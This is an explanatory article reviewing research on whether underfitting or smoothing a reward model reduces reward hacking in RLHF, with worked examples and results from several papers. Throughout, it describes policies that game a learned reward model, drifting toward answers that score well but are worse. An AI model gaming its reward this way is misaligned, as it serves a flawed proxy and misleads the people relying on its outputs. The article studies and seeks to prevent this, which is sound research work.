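# Does underfitting or smoothing a reward model make it harder to exploit?

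## How reward models are trained, exploited and tested

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has picked the better one. They then train a language model or an image generator, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Programs can now check many mathematics and coding answers directly, which makes reward models less necessary there. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that these checks don't cover helpfulness, safety, tone or style, so learned rewards are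 still needed for those.

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that trains hard against one drifts towards bad answers that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they disagree about how to prevent it. Some think a reward model fitted less closely to its data, or one with smoother scores, has fewer exploitable mistakes. Others think the most accurate model is also the hardest to exploit. A third group doubts that either a looser fit or greater accuracy is enough and wants developers to train for robustness directly.

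### From comparisons to scores

The usual training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the margin, meaning the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

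If y₁ is the answer that the judge picked, the loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

and training lowers the average of this over all pairs. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 to 73%, a margin of 2 to 88% and a margin of 4 to 98%. The loss drops from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it never reaches zero. So even on a pair that the model already ranks correctly, the loss still pushes the margin wider. A large network with enough passes over the data can become very confident about a label that was close to a coin flip, which is one reason for wanting to hold it back.

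Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score does not change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues were able to shift their scores to make human-written demonstrations average zero. The difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that the first beats the second.

InstructGPT also provides an early example of a reward model fitting its data too closely. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in up to eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and improved both validation loss and accuracy (the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly). Accuracy had little room to rise further, since the labelers agreed with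 one another about 73% of the time. The reward models reached 72% accuracy on the labelers who had supplied their training data and 70% on other labelers.

### Two ways of using the scores

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model than reinforcement learning. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

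Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, π0. The standard measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares the two methods on image generators, notes that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Experimenters commonly use this upper bound as the actual value. The bound is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

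In reinforcement learning, developers usually charge the policy for moving. They maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the price. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training.

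This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. Put that back into the objective and it becomes β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. In words, the best policy takes the starting policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An answer that π0 could never produce stays impossible.

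*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that varying β in this formula gives the highest reward achievable at every KL divergence. Training moves toward this limit, but a particular run may end well short of it. In the paper's tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it.

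### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against one reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, human preference fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

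Selection makes a reward model exploitable. Each proxy score can be treated as true quality plus an error, so choosing the answers with the highest scores favours both high quality and large errors that raise the score. Stronger selection gives more weight to the errors. Optimization also changes which answers the policy produces. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can predict preferences well on the answers it was trained on and still fail on those from an optimized policy, some of which hardly occurred in the original data.

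Measuring this curve with human judges takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any answer without more human labels, the loss from exploitation can easily be measured and plotted.

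Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a larger version of this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, both by best-of-n and by reweighting the stored answers with the exponential formula above.

Studying best-of-n this way takes especially little compute, because one pool of answers serves for every n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes the calculation for a pool of N = 256 answers, sorted from lowest to highest proxy score. In a random draw of n answers, the one at rank i is selected when it is drawn and the other n−1 all come from the i−1 answers below it. The probability of this is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by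 these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected gold reward with no further sampling.

Gao and colleagues print one question in full, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected:

| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mussels, with remarks on clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
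| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws are enough to find the right answer, and thirty are enough to lose it again. (Single questions are erratic. The curves become smooth only as averages over many questions.)

### What a gold model cannot show

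In the last row of that table, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, which most people would not do. A gold model is also a learned model and makes errors, and where the proxy and gold models make the same error, the test records the exploit as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want, and they warn that results may not carry over to real settings because reward models correlate with one another.

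Gold labels can also be too consistent to reproduce the fall in quality seen with human labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on preferences from crowdworkers and saw the usual rise and fall in quality. When a single GPT-4 prompt acted as the judge instead, quality no longer fell, although the prompt matched the majority view of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). The fall returned when they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Their explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. A single human label disagreed with the majority of three other human labels 35% of the time, while labels from the GPT-4 prompt disagreed with one another by the same measure only 10% of the time.

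Noisy labels are one of the main problems that early stopping and label smoothing are supposed to guard against, so whether an experiment includes them matters a good deal for the dispute over underfitting. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, so their labels contained no noise. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiments with and without noise, and 34% of the labels differed between the two versions. The noisy version is more realistic, but its noise is independent from pair to pair, whereas people who share a taste for long answers will make correlated errors.

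*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings instead of a gold model. It takes texts that several people have rated, treats one rater or an AI judge as the proxy, and uses the remaining human ratings as the truth. Its checks only go up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is weaker optimization than choosing the better of two answers (best-of-2, about 0.19).

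### Rescaling scores and reordering answers

The disputed remedies act at different stages. Early stopping ends the reward model's training before it fits the data as closely as it could. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets such as 0.9 and 0.1, so that the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of log 9, about 2.2, instead of continuing to fall as the margin widens. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models by taking their mean or minimum, or by subtracting a penalty where they disagree. Calibration adjusts the scores so that predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies, most simply by dividing every score by a constant T.

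Any of these can help only if it changes the order of the answers, because best-of-n uses only the order. If a transformation makes every score smaller but leaves the same answer on top, best-of-n still returns that answer. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they calibrated their proxies after the experiments, noting that it "does not affect BoN at all".

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy depends on the scores r through exp(r/β). Dividing every score by T changes this to exp(r/(Tβ)), which is the same as multiplying the penalty by T. For example, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

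Take a prompt with three possible answers. A is mediocre, with a gold reward of 0. B is good, with a gold reward of 1. C is bad, at −1, but exploits a flaw in the reward model. The starting policy gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, for an average gold reward of 0.38. The proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, so C is a wrong winner. The formula for the optimal policy gives:

| Proxy scores of A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Gold reward | KL |
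| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% | −0.16 | 2.31 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (halved) | 0.25 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (halved) | 0.125 | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% | −0.16 | 2.31 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 (reordered) | 0.25 | 2.7% | 96.9% | 0.3% | 0.97 | 0.79 |

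Halving the scores while holding β at 0.25 raises gold reward from −0.16 to 0.58, but only because the penalty is now heavier relative to the scores. Lowering β to 0.125 returns gold reward to −0.16, so the softer reward model is no more robust. Halving the scores also has no effect on best-of-n, where C wins whenever it is among the n draws, which happens 10% of the time for n = 10 and 63% of the time for n = 100. In the last row, by contrast, C scores below B, so stronger optimization leads to B.

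An order-preserving change does not have to be uniform. Suppose that some squashing function lowers C from 2 to 1.1 and leaves A and B alone. At β = 0.25 C's share falls to 3.6%, an improvement that no choice of β could have produced with the old scores. But C is still on top, and at β = 0.025 it is back to 58%. Squashing postpones the failure, and only a change in the order can remove it. (A cap that gives B and C equal scores is a case of its own, because C loses its lead without B gaining one.)

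The formula that Choi and colleagues derive for gentle optimization also implies that, at a given KL divergence, the scale of the proxy scores doesn't affect the gain in true quality. For a small KL divergence d, the gain is approximately A√d + Bd, where A is √2 times the covariance of gold and proxy scores, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy scores. Dividing every proxy score by T changes neither A nor B, because the T cancels in both.

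Of the four remedies, calibration by a single constant only rescales the scores, while the other three can change how answers are ranked. A network that stopped training earlier, or trained on softer labels, will score unfamiliar answers somewhat differently, and an ensemble changes the ranking wherever its members disagree strongly enough. The answers that change rank may not be the exploited ones, so experiments are needed to check whether they are.

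### A fair test

The table also shows that comparing two reward models at the same β favours the one with smaller scores, regardless of its errors. A fair comparison holds the amount of optimization equal. This is easy with best-of-n, where all reward models "face the same optimization pressure at a given n" (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*). With reinforcement learning, it means comparing policies at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same effect, and some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward.

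Proxy scores cannot show whether a reward model is harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by best-of-n, with n from 1 to 405. The plain Bradley–Terry model scored its own selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored those selections the lowest of the three sets. The gap between proxy and gold scores is a natural measure of exploitation, but it is also unreliable because rescaling the proxy changes it.

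Besides comparing reward models at equal optimization, a test has to compare their peaks. The peak is the highest gold reward that a policy reaches at any amount of optimization, and it is the measure that Aouad and colleagues use. Without it, a reward model that scores answers at random could pass the test despite being useless, because best-of-n against it returns an average answer for every n, so gold reward never falls and the curve shows no overoptimization. The test also has to measure gold reward beyond the peak, because finding the peak requires gold scores, and a developer who has only the proxy may optimize well past it. A reward model that is harder to exploit should yield more gold reward under strong optimization, at the same n or the same KL divergence, and its peak should be at least as high.

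## The case for holding a reward model back from fitting its data

Preference datasets cover some kinds of answer thousands of times and others once or twice. The Bradley–Terry loss does not adjust for this, so a network that trains for long enough will give the winner of a single comparison a very high score based on one person's choice. Such scores barely affect accuracy because they concern so few pairs. But optimization moves the policy towards the highest scores regardless of the evidence behind them, and a fully fitted reward model gives its most extreme scores where it has the least evidence. If reward models fail this way, fitting the data less closely should remove many of the falsely high scores with little loss of accuracy.

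### One comparison against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 therefore has a 73% chance of beating either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3.

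Option 1 will win about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the margin that fits them best is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. With the single comparison, whichever option wins has won every time, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity. There is a 27% chance that option 3 wins, in which case full fitting puts it infinitely far above option 1, and a policy trained hard on the scores gets a reward of 0 when it could have had 1.

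A 27% failure rate matters because a language model can produce a great many rare answers, and a single overrated one is enough to make the reward model exploitable. Suppose ten rare options are each worth 0 and are each compared once with option 1. The chance that at least one of them wins its comparison is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%.

Collecting more data helps only if it reaches the rare options. Zhu and colleagues note that if the mix of comparisons stays fixed, full fitting converges on the true rewards as the dataset grows. But for any dataset size n above 500, they can construct a case in which the fitted model's expected loss is as large as one likes, with a probability of at least 9%. The trick is to let option 3 appear in only one comparison out of every n. (The 9% comes from multiplying the 36% chance that option 3 appears exactly once by the chance that it then wins.)

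### Stopping early

Zhu and colleagues show that if all three scores start equal, a single step of gradient descent moves each score in proportion to the option's net wins, meaning the comparisons it won minus those it lost. If option 3's single comparison went the wrong way, the net wins are about 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Option 1 scores highest because option 3's lucky win adds only 1 to its net wins. They offer this as an explanation of why developers get good results from training reward models for only one or two passes over the data.

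Training can also stop anywhere between about step 10 and step 600 and still get the common pair right without producing the false peak at option 3. With a step size of 1 on the average loss, the margin between options 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its final value after about ten steps. The single comparison supplies only a thousandth of the gradient, so option 3 doesn't overtake option 1 until about step 600.

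Net wins are a crude measure of quality, though, because they also depend on how often an option appears. An option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, so it outranks one that won 95 of 100, which has 90.

This can make early stopping fail in the opposite direction, by underrating a good option. If option 3's true reward is 3 instead of 0, it wins its single comparison 88% of the time, and full fitting correctly ranks it first when it wins. With full fitting, a policy that always picks the top-ranked option gets an average reward of 2.76. With early stopping, option 1 ranks first whichever way the comparison goes, so the policy always gets 1. In the original example, early stopping raised the average from 0.73 to 1, a gain of 0.27, but here it lowers the average by 1.76.

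Early stopping builds in an assumption that rarely seen answers are no better than common ones. That is probably right most of the time for a competent language model, since there are more ways to spoil a good answer than to improve it. But reinforcement learning is partly meant to find unusual answers that are better, and a reward model that discounts all rare answers will miss them.

### Validation loss as a stopping rule

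The usual practice is to stop training when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. As precedent, Zhu and colleagues cite the limit of one epoch (one pass over the data) that Ouyang and colleagues ran into with InstructGPT. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) set aside 1% of their training pairs and chose to train for two epochs, because the validation loss had levelled off by then and a third epoch brought no improvement. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. They trained for only one epoch when updating every parameter, which overfits more easily.

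Stopping at the lowest validation loss gives a training run's best fit to new comparisons. People who want the most accurate reward model possible would stop there too, so none of this is underfitting in the disputed sense. The more radical proposal is to stop earlier and accept a worse fit.

The three-option example gives a reason to consider holding a reward model back. Held-out pairs have the same imbalance as the training pairs, so the rare pairs barely affect validation loss. By the time option 3 has risen one point above option 1, the expected validation loss has gone up by about 0.0004, from about 0.58. In a validation set of a thousand pairs, random noise would easily hide a change that small. The loss curve would look flat for hundreds of steps while the wrong option came to score highest.

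Stopping at the best validation loss isn't enough to prevent overoptimization in practice either. When Zhu and colleagues tested reward models on language tasks, they took each one from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Policies trained against the plain Bradley–Terry models still overoptimized within a few thousand steps. Neither their experiment nor that of Yang and colleagues, who also went by validation loss, tests whether a checkpoint from before the minimum would have held up better. A four-epoch test by Gao and colleagues and a study called *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* bear on that question more directly.

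### Softer labels

In the three-option example, label smoothing with targets of 0.9 and 0.1 holds option 3's lead to about 2.2, which limits the damage under a KL penalty. If the starting policy picks each option a third of the time and β is 1, the optimal policy picks option 3 in 86% of samples instead of all of them. But option 3 still has the highest reward, so best-of-n picks it exactly as before. Smoothing also shrinks the margin between options 1 and 2 from 1.0 to 0.78, because it softens the thousand labels whose average was already right.

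The problem with uniform smoothing is that it treats every label as equally doubtful. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which labels were doubtful. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, in different orders, from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the answer the labeler had rejected above the one the labeler had chosen, even though they had trained on that label.

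GPT-4's labels on held-out pairs suggest that the models were often right. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, although its labels are almost all correct. Its training loss dropped quickly to zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing kept the training loss away from zero and improved performance significantly. This fits the case for holding back,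 since the harm came from overconfidence on easy pairs rather than wrong labels.

Smoothing also helped on the lowest tenth, where most labels are probably wrong. It had almost no effect on a group of pairs whose answers were about equally good.

For their full reward model, they smoothed only the pairs with a negative average margin. They also changed the loss to require a wider margin on pairs where the ten models' scores showed a stronger preference. They then trained policies by PPO with no KL penalty. The KL divergence rose steadily with the smoothed reward model, but with the baseline it fluctuated a lot and rose sharply late in training. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy clearly better than the baseline's on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary requests for help.

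It isn't clear how much of this is due to softness. Reward models trained on flipped labels, where the winner and loser of each suspect pair were swapped, gave similarly steady training, so the benefit may come from removing the wrong labels. The study also has no gold model, and KL divergence can rise smoothly while a policy learns to exploit its reward model. According to the paper, flipping and smoothing work "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

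Another result from Wang and colleagues bears on early stopping. On the original validation set, the baseline scored higher than the reward models trained on corrected labels. They call this overfitting to noise, because the validation set contains the same kinds of labeling error as the training set. On pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled, the baseline's performance fluctuated, while the corrected models were more stable. A developer who relied on the original validation set would have chosen the baseline.

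Smoothing every label did badly in a direct test. Yang and colleagues trained reward models based on Mistral-7B with targets of 0.9 and 0.1, then optimized against them by best-of-n and by PPO. Proxy scores rose while gold scores fell rapidly, and smoothing did worse than the other baselines. Smoothing didn't help accuracy much either. In one set of runs on 400,000 pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source was 71.5% with smoothing and 72.1% without.

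That is evidence against smoothing as a general remedy, with two reservations. The training labels in the optimization test came from the gold model, apparently with no noise added, so there were few wrong labels whose effect smoothing could reduce. Also, the smoothed loss printed in the paper's appendix has the same margin in both terms, where one should be reversed. As printed, the formula is the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.8, which would not cap the margins. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what the experiment tested.

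### Revising labels during training

The method that gives *Iterative Data Smoothing* its name softens labels individually, according to how much the model has learned about each pair. Every comparison has a label q, which starts at 1 for the answer that won. Training alternates between two updates:

parameters ← parameters − α · (gradient of the loss, using the current labels)

q ← (1 − λ)·q + λ·σ(margin)

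Here α is the step size and λ sets how fast the labels change. The first update moves the scores towards the labels, and the second moves each label towards the probability the model now gives that outcome.

The effect on each pair depends on whether the model's scores or the labels change faster. A pair with a thousand comparisons produces a large gradient, so the model's prediction reaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. A pair with one comparison produces a tiny gradient, so its scores stay close together and the prediction stays near 1/2 while the label moves down toward it. Once the label and prediction agree, training on the pair no longer pushes the scores apart. This requires λ to be much smaller than α times the common pair's share of the data, and much larger than α times the rare pair's share.

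In the three-option example those shares are almost 1 and about 0.001, so α = 1 and λ = 0.01 will do. The wrong label falls from 1 to about 0.40. (It ends below 1/2 because option 1 has meanwhile gained from its wins over option 2.) The remedies compare as follows when the single comparison goes the wrong way:

| Training | Score of option 1 minus option 2 | Score of option 3 minus option 1 | Top option |
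| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| Full fitting | 1.0 | infinite | 3 |
| One gradient step of size 1 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 1 |
| Smoothing to 0.9, then full fitting | 0.78 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Iterative data smoothing | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1 |

Iterative data smoothing estimates the common pair almost exactly and still keeps option 3's reward low, without anyone having to choose when to stop training. But like early stopping, it discards a correct label if option 3 really is the best option and wins its single comparison. The data are then the same as if option 3 had won by chance, so the method can't distinguish the two cases.

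Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the scores and labels converge, all scores become equal and the reward model has learned nothing. On their analysis, the method works only because training ends before that happens. Their proof assumes that all comparisons of a pair share one label. If each comparison has its own label, as in the update rule above, training can converge at any point where labels and predictions agree, and the scores need not become equal. They also tried reducing the weight of uncertain comparisons instead of changing their labels. This variant behaves better in the limit, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfit.

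The first test of the main method used simulated problems with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. The method reached the best available reward under strong optimization. Full fitting overoptimized, as did a version that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. But the test used only one random seed, and in this kind of problem the outcome for full fitting depends on how one or two comparisons happen to fall, so a single run can show that the failure occurs but not how often.

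The language-model test is more informative. Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to relabel the HH-RLHF comparisons, drawing winners at random according to its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy. They trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against each by PPO. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, whereas with iterative smoothing the loss kept falling until it converged. Gold reward fell after a few thousand PPO steps with the ordinary reward models but kept growing with the smoothed ones. They set λ to 0.7, so after one update a label was already 70% the model's own prediction. They also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, since a bad set of revised labels could harm the model.

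When the experiment was repeated on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, the ordinary reward model's test accuracy hardly dropped with further training, and the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy. The policies' gold rewards still differed significantly. This is some of the better evidence that accuracy misses part of what makes a reward model exploitable.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Both methods used the same KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues describe the results by training step rather than by KL divergence. Softer labels tend to produce smaller scores, so some of the advantage could come from weaker optimization.

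Their analysis traces overoptimization to variance in the preference data, but they say that bias may contribute too. None of the methods described so far would help with bias. If most labelers favour confident-sounding answers, that preference shows up in thousands of comparisons. The reward model learns it first, so early stopping doesn't keep it out. Iterative smoothing treats the preference as well established, and may even soften the labels of the few people who disagreed.

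### Limiting what the scores can depend on

A reward model can also be held back by restricting which features of an answer it can use. The bluntest way is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a small scoring layer on top. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with a milder restriction of their own, the generalizable reward model (GRM). All three used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. These are their accuracy figures, in percent, on held-out pairs from the training source and on two datasets from elsewhere, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench:

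| Training pairs | Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
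| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 training pairs, freezing the network lowers the score on familiar data by almost 4 points and raises it on HHH-Alignment by almost 4. This is the trade-off expected from underfitting, although the MT-Bench score does not improve. With 40,000 pairs the advantage disappears, and with 400,000 the frozen model is worse on every test. How far to hold a reward model back seems to depend heavily on the amount of training data.

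GRM does better than both at every size. A reward model normally starts out as a language model with its output layer removed and a new, randomly initialized scoring layer in its place. Gradients from the random layer can damage useful features that the network learned in pretraining. GRM keeps the old output layer next to the new one and trains the network on both tasks:

loss = (1 − α)·(reward loss) + α·(text loss)

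In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The default weight α is only 0.01, and accuracy on unfamiliar data was lower at both 0 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues derive the text loss by training the reward model against a policy that tries to maximize the reward model's score. To make this practical, they replaced that policy with the old output layer, so the final method has no adversary and works more like a way to preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

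The exploitability tests used proxies trained on 20,000 pairs that a 7-billion-parameter gold model had labeled. Best-of-n was run on 1,000 new prompts, with up to 405 answers each. With proxies based on Mistral-7B, GRM raised the average gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. Smaller scores cannot explain this gap, because best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores. In PPO without a KL penalty, gold reward soon began to fall for the ordinary reward models but kept rising for GRM. With a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, most of the other methods overoptimized more severely, while GRM still peaked above 1.0 with no significant decline. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With proxies based on Gemma, it preferred GRM's answer on 68 prompts and the ordinary model's on 27, and with proxies based on Mistral, it preferred GRM's on 73 and the ordinary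 model's on 21.

GRM peaks higher and holds up better under strong optimization. But it is also the more accurate reward model, on both familiar and new data. This makes the result hard to use as evidence for underfitting, because it equally supports the view that accuracy protects a reward model.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, charge the reward model for the information it uses. The network turns each answer into a short list of numbers, but instead of passing on exact values it gives a mean and a spread for each and draws a random sample. A second, smaller network computes the score from the sample alone. The training loss is

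loss = −log σ(score of winner − score of loser) + w·(information cost of both answers)

The information penalty is the KL divergence between the distribution that the network produced for an answer and a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. If the two are identical, the penalty is zero, but a sample from the distribution carries no information about the answer. To pass on a feature of the answer, the network has to shift a mean or narrow a spread, which increases the penalty. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of preferences enough to outweigh the added penalty. This design is called an information bottleneck.

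In simulations, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. When PPO trained a policy against the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell in the later stages while the proxy's scores rose, and it fell further with flipped labels. With InfoRM, the gold reward kept growing with or without flipped labels. InfoRM also remained effective when the policy's training prompts came from a different dataset, while the ordinary proxy got much worse.

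Miao and colleagues ran the ordinary proxy with a range of KL penalties to check whether InfoRM's advantage came merely from producing smaller scores. If it did, some value of the penalty should have reproduced InfoRM's results. Raising the penalty helped up to 0.001 and then hurt, and no setting matched InfoRM.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the resulting policies, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The policy trained with InfoRM beat one trained with an ordinary reward model in 54.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 70.4% and lost 11.6%. Its lead on helpfulness was smaller when the ordinary reward model was combined with a KL penalty, with 49.0% wins and 19.5% losses.

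The argument for the bottleneck is less convincing for shared biases. Miao and colleagues give length as an example of the irrelevant information it should remove, since labelers like detail and reward models learn to score longer answers higher. But the training loss preserves whatever predicts the labels. If longer answers win more often, length is a useful predictor that takes little information to encode, and a tight bottleneck could well keep it over a subtler feature, such as whether the details are correct. The bottleneck should, however, remove the many weak, accidental patterns that each fit a few training pairs.

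Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four newer or comparable language models. The results against an ordinary reward model remained strong. Against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty they were mixed. These are InfoRM's wins, ties and losses in percent, again with GPT-4 as the judge and with no KL penalty on InfoRM's side:

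| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 |

InfoRM wins easily on helpfulness. It roughly ties on harmlessness, and it loses more often than it wins there with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Restricting the reward model did not remove the need to restrict the policy.

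Miao and colleagues respond by adding a penalty on the policy, computed from the bottleneck's compressed representations. GPT-4 flagged answers that showed signs of reward hacking, and these lay far from the starting policy's answers in the space of those representations. The penalty grows with that distance, adjusted for how much the starting policy's answers vary in each direction. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this penalty won 33.9% of the harmlessness comparisons against the version trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and lost 27.1%.

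## The case that a more accurate reward model is harder to exploit

Whenever a policy exploits a reward model by earning a high score with a bad answer, the reward model has ranked that answer above a better one, and a test pair containing the two would count against its accuracy. So the obvious way to make a reward model harder to exploit is to make it more accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n, no reward model does better than one that ranks every pair correctly. On this view, underfitting only adds mistakes, and GRM resisted exploitation because it was more accurate.

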